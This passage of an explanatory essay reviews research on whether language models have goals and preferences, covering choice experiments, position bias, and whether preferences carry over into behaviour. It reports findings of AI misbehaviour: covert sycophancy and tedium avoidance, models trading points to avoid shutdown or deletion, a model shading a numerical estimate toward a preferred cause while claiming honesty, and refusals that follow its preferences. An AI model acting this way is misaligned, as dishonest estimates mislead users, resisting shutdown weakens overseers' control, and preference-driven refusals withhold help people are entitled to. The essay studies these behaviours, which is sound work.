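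The researchers then trained another classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often failed because it was wrong about where things were, rather than because it wasn't trying to reach the goal. Arghal and colleagues had evidence of this false belief besides the move it was meant to explain, unlike an economist who invents a false belief to excuse an odd choice.

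The evidence isn't strong, though. In an open grid, two of the four moves often bring you closer to the goal, so a wrong map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed map less well than the real one. When the researchers altered the model's activity in one layer, its moves didn't change, so they haven't shown that the model uses this map to choose its moves.

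### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score describes how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself. Their best argument is that we can always add another condition to a goal, and the observed behaviour may fit the goal with or without it. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

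Further tests can settle some of these questions. We can swap the cheese for a different kind, or let the mouse reach it but not eat it until tomorrow. But MacDermott and colleagues prove a result that makes part of the problem worse. If the mouse's choices affect whether it eats only by affecting whether it reaches the cheese, its score for some goal about reaching the cheese must be at least as high as its score for any goal about eating. So a goal may score highly only because it is a means to something else. To find out, we would have to separate reaching the cheese from eating it.

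Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these measures treat the mouse as the only agent. If two mice are racing for the cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. MacDermott and colleagues' results don't answer this objection.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion about agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that we can't say whether a system is an agent until we have chosen where its boundary lies, what would make it the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. Otherwise we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They call these choices arbitrary but suggest we might make them by asking which options give us the most power to predict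 or explain.

Once we have fixed the goals, the rival description and the situations, the predictive gain doesn't depend on who calculates it, so the answer isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, a train's speed depends on a frame of reference, but everyone can agree that it is doing 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground. The risk is that an observer will choose the goals, the rival description and the situations after seeing the behaviour, as an economist might redescribe someone's options to remove a cycle in their preferences.

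*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends the more realist view that if it is useful, or even indispensable, to explain a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. This seems plausible for systems like AlphaGo's network, for which nobody has a comparably short alternative description. It is less convincing for the thermostat, since describing it with a goal is no more useful than describing it without one.

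## What have choice experiments shown about language models?

When researchers offer a capable language model many choices between two options, one ranking usually fits most of its answers. The ranking is more informative if it also predicts what the model does in other settings, just as Meehl's sunflower seeds had to reinforce lever pressing as well as turns in a maze.

### Stated choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put such choices to 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed each model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They repeated each question because a model's output is partly random, and they presented the options in both orders.

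They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², choosing numbers that brought this formula as close as possible to the answers:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes each have a variance of 0.5 and their averages differ by 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84 percent of the time.

The largest models produced a cycle in less than 1 percent of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered at random. In two OpenAI models, the rankings also stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, reworded them or placed them after long software logs.

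Some tests required more than a choice between "A" and "B". In one, the researchers asked models which painting they would save from a burning museum and let them answer freely. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predicted free answers too, though far from perfectly.

The utilities can also imply trade-offs that nobody asked the model about directly. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, a·ln(N) + b, to the utility of N lives in each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. The exchange rate depends on the fitted curve as well as on the model's answers.

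Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". But all these results come from answers to hypothetical questions, and the answers had no consequences for the model or anyone else.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten companies. In each trial, a model saw two tasks, named the one it chose on the first line of its reply, and then had to start on it.

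In the first of three designs, the model chose between a list of items and a list of the same kind that was twice as long. Some lists were tedious, such as temperatures to convert or words to alphabetise, and others were creative, such as metaphors or crossword clues to write. A model might choose short lists just to write less, so Wang and colleagues compared tedious and creative lists that required the same amount of output. If a model took the shorter list 70 percent of the time for tedious work and 40 percent for creative work, its tedium aversion would be the difference, 0.3.

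Most models were averse to tedium in this sense, and the more capable ones tended to be more averse. The correlation between aversion and an index of benchmark scores was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second figure could be chance (p = 0.10).

The models may have been avoiding possible mistakes rather than tedium. A model can get a temperature conversion wrong but can hardly get a metaphor wrong, so one that tended to avoid long lists on which it might make mistakes would show the same pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering tedious tasks that are impossible to get wrong.

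In the second design, models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues took 180 questions from Quora in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They made a tenth category, "leisure", from essays the models had written when told to write about anything they wanted. Another model labelled 84 percent of these essays "contemplative". Wang and colleagues then selected some of the essays and had a language model invent a Quora-style question that might have prompted each one. An essay about fungi led to a question about why scientists are only now discovering so much about them.

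Wang and colleagues found that nearly every model chose leisure questions over every other category. They measured preferences in Elo points, the scale used in chess, on which a category with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of being chosen. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically over 600 points, so the model would choose the favourite about 97 percent of the time or more.

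So what models write when left alone predicts which questions they choose to answer. However, a machine wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others. Wang and colleagues tried to make the leisure questions as casual as the human-written ones, but something about the style of the leisure questions may still have attracted the models, which also favoured well-written questions in general. The models also didn't stay contemplative when they were given free time with a terminal and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

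The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A question that a model rated high on this feature scored 310 points lower than an otherwise similar question that it rated low, so the model would choose it over the other only about 14 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy".

The third design used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark published by OpenAI. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over work in real estate or retail. The researchers cut each reply off after 300 tokens (word-pieces), but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

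Anthropic has published similar measurements in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report task preferences, but only for Claude models and on five dimensions: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

Wang and colleagues call these preferences revealed, not stated, because the model has to do the task it chooses. They compare the design to experiments in which people are paid according to their choices. The comparison assumes that it matters to a model which task it does, as money matters to people. If it doesn't matter, having to do the task gives the model no reason to choose differently. The design still prevents a model from choosing a task and then not doing it.

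### Whatever comes first

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. But the order in which the options appeared caused some of the cycles.

Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so if a model always took the first one, its three pairwise choices among any three questions would look like coin tosses, and a quarter of all sets of three would contain a cycle. Several models came close to this rate. The table converts some of the reported biases into the chance that a model takes the first of two options it otherwise ranks equally.

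| Model | First of two questions | First of two work tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues removed this effect when they calculated Elo scores, but not when they counted cycles. They also repeated the count without the models whose bias was 200 points or more, which is enough to favour one position about 76 percent of the time. For questions, this left 14 models and a correlation of −0.60. The correlation between the models' ranks weakened more, from −0.65 to −0.43, and a correlation of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.13). For work tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42). So we have some evidence that more capable models are more coherent in choosing questions, but little evidence of this for work tasks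 once we leave out the strongly biased models.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models. They say that cycles in a model's choices are incoherent whether they come from the order in which the options appear or from an inconsistent utility function. That is true if the options are the tasks themselves, but a model that always picks the first task is consistent if the options are described as "the first task" and "the second task".

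Position raises the problem of option description again, in a form that is harder to dismiss. We could reject "A when the alternative is B" because it applies only to menus that contain B. "The first option" applies to every menu, so it yields predictions that could fail. Those predictions hold for Llama 3.3 70B with both questions and work tasks, but they fail for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually took the second question but the first work task. Whether to count position as part of the option depends on what we want to predict. We should use the order to forecast Llama's next answer, but average over both orders to find out which work it favours.

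Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. It always took the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They also found that averaging the two orders, which treats such cases as ties, made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices.

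We can describe GPT-4o's answers just as well by saying that it chose as if the car were worth $3,500 and appearing first were worth another $1,000. Averaging over both orders would work equally well whether it cancelled out a liking for the first position or represented indifference, so we can't tell from the better predictions which description is right. A behaviourist could reply that both describe the same disposition.

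### Reading utilities from a model's scores

With a language model, researchers can sometimes look at the numbers that produce a choice. The model calculates a score uᵢ for every token it might output next, and then outputs token i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ)/Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the output is. This is the formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent, with scores in place of rewards and 1/τ in place of β. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists use the same formula for people whose utilities vary at random. They therefore treat the scores as utilities that an economist can observe directly.

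Every model of this kind has such scores, including one that always answers "A". If the scores alone were enough to count as preferences, the definitional charge would apply, because no model could fail to choose what it "prefers". Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by testing whether the scores stay consistent across menus, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

In one study, twelve models chose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another with 12 and 20 percent. All the models were risk-averse, to different degrees. Their rankings contained almost no cycles, and they rejected any investment with both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation. But moving an investment to another place in the list, or adding a clearly inferior third option, changed how strongly a model favoured one investment over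 another. The choice itself usually changed only when the model was close to indifferent.

Buchanan and Foster also gave an open model a chosen attitude to risk by training it further. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found preferences that were even easier to change. Most models favoured equal splits in games where they divided money, but hiding the social context shifted them towards keeping more for themselves.

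### Do the preferences carry over?

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the general principles models endorsed with the choices they made in specific scenarios. For example, they asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then whether a self-driving car should swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one or two people instead. For GPT-4.1, the share of answers that favoured a given principle differed by an average of 37 percentage points between the general and specific questions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average difference was 36 points.

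Not all these differences are inconsistencies. Someone can consistently be willing to sacrifice one person to save five but not to save two. In another pair of questions, Gu and colleagues asked the model whether people value looks over money in a partner, then had it play Peter and choose between a richer woman and a more attractive one. Peter's choice need not match the model's answer about people in general. Wang and colleagues don't regard the specific choices as revealed preferences, because those choices are hypothetical too.

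*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences from direct questions and uses them to predict the last round of a game. The comparison is cleaner because the model has no future rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself ended up with.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues address the argument from belief by asking the model for its probabilities as well as its choice. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 20 percent and recommends treatment. If it is minimising expected loss, it must weight failing to treat a sick patient at least four times as heavily as treating a healthy one. Its choices in other cases can then be checked against this ratio. Wang and colleagues report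 that the models in this study were only moderately coherent.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested whether models would give up points to avoid a penalty. They told eight models to earn as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3. Choosing 3 earned the most points but came with a penalty, such as shutdown, human supervision or a chance of deletion, at an intensity from 0 to 10. A sixth version instead offered the model free time for choosing 2.

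Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the three points until the chance of deletion reached about 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 gave them up at any chance of deletion but ignored most of the other penalties. Mikaelson and colleagues found a coherent trade-off in only five of the 48 combinations of model and penalty or reward, and no trade-off in 26.

These figures probably understate how consistent the models were. A model that always chooses 3 has a coherent ranking that puts points above everything else, and the instructions told it to maximise points. A trade-off also counted as coherent only if it moved in one direction at every step from 0 to 10. With 50 answers per step, chance alone could break a steady trend.

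To test whether models avoided shutdown only because it would stop them from earning more points, Mikaelson and colleagues told them that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed its choices, so future points were probably not its reason for avoiding penalties such as shutdown. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers count as partial support for the future-points explanation. But they had collected only a fifth as many answers, and the estimated effect had shrunk only from −0.20 to −0.16. The researchers described the penalties to the models but did not impose them.

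The UK AI Security Institute tested preferences against later behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models compare 72 possible recipients of donations, making 2,556 pairs. In separate conversations, they then asked for advice and help:

- **Advice on where to donate.** The models recommended the recipients they preferred, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.
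- **Refusals.** The models refused more often to give donation advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.
- **Reading questions.** When correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no clear difference.
- **Longer tasks with tools.** Preferences made no detectable difference to performance.

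Donation advice is the weakest test of whether the ranking predicts other behaviour, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. Refusing is a different kind of behaviour, so the ranking predicts more than the answers that defined it. However, training may have made models cautious about controversial organisations, which could cause both the low ranking and the refusals.

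### Working for a preferred outcome

We expect someone to work harder if she wants an outcome and believes that good work will bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do the same. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting.

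The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes. The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work written for a preferred outcome also did no better than work written with no outcome on offer.

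When the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, the models wrote better in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the encouraged version won about 77 percent of the time. They wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, and that writing won about 40 percent of the time against versions written with no promised outcome.

A model might not take the promised prize seriously. A commenter on *Do LLMs have desires* said that it is hard to tell an AI that lives depend on its essay while keeping the task realistic. But the harmful outcomes did affect the writing, so models don't simply ignore such promises. The result is a problem for anyone who thinks the fitted utilities are preferences in the functionalist's sense. Functionalists expect a preference for something to combine with beliefs about how to achieve it.

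In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They then reversed the rule. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever side helped the good cause, though the prompt asked for accuracy. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million spots and lowered its estimate step by step to 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million, while insisting that it was being honest.

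In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models to rate leisure activities, then separately asked them to pick one of two at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they could have used a clock to choose randomly. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

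These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. In both the giraffe bet and the competition with harmful prizes, one outcome was plainly bad. Zhou and Ackerman's preferred and less preferred outcomes were mostly both good, such as saving lives in one country or another. A model's broad distinction between good and bad outcomes may affect its work even if its finer rankings don't. The leisure ratings were finer, but they affected a choice between two named activities, not the quality of the model's work.

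### Whose preferences are they?

The same network can produce several coherent rankings when prompts tell it to answer as different people. Mazeika and colleagues had a model choose as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with those for Donald Trump.

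A language model always answers in some context, and companies train it to answer as a helpful assistant by default. We can't observe what it prefers outside its roles, as we can with an actor who plays Macbeth, so the comparison with an actor doesn't show that none of these preferences is the model's own. Wang and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Gilg and others on preferences that depend on the persona, as evidence that a model's behaviour largely follows the character it is imitating. They add that a preference for avoiding tedious work is odd in a helpful assistant.

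Some preferences are hard to change with a persona. Cook and colleagues found that personas were less effective at changing choices than reframing the game, and Slama and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' values stayed stable across a range of personas.

A behaviourist can treat the persona as part of the situation and say that the model is disposed to choose one way as an assistant and another way as Trump. This account still makes predictions if each persona's ranking stays the same across many menus. It would be empty, however, if we invented a new persona whenever a choice surprised us. The intentional stance gives us reason to attribute the preferences to the character rather than the network when knowing the character lets us predict the answers.

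### Should we call these preferences?

The researchers mean different things by "preference". Wang and colleagues mean stable dispositions to choose, and take no position on whether models have experiences. Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue their values in every context. Mikaelson and colleagues set a stricter standard because they were looking for signs of consciousness, and they found little evidence of unified agency. Mazeika and colleagues attribute the most to models, and recommend viewing AI systems as having goals and values of their own.

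Sceptics often say that models only imitate people, and *Mimicry without understanding*, a 2026 paper, gives an example. It describes people who chose 28 units of one invented currency, Tenits, over 26 of another, Tanas. They could have done so just because 28 is more than 26, so their choice didn't reveal a preference for Tenits as a currency. GPT-4o inferred such a preference every time, and the models tested then copied the misread preference by favouring options paid in the currency that people had chosen.

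A copied preference can still be a preference, since people also acquire tastes by copying. The example is a more serious problem for predicting choices, because if a model takes Tenits only when the prompt mentions people who did, we shouldn't expect it to take them without that mention. Researchers can check this by removing the mention from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are "emergent", because training doesn't obviously explain them. For instance, companies reward models for doing tedious work and have little reason to reward musing about silence. Emergent preferences would be evidence that the models aren't merely imitating an assistant. But the researchers had no versions of the models from before the companies' final training, so they couldn't tell which stage of training produced which preference.

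A behaviourist has good reason to say that some models prefer certain questions or donation recipients, provided the ranking holds across wordings, orders and separate conversations, because attributing a preference lets us predict choices we haven't seen. A functionalist should be more hesitant, because Zhou and Ackerman's models reliably chose one outcome over another but worked no harder to bring it about. If a person did this, we would say either that she didn't believe her work made a difference or that she didn't much care about the outcome. Nobody has yet shown which explanation, if either, is true of the models.
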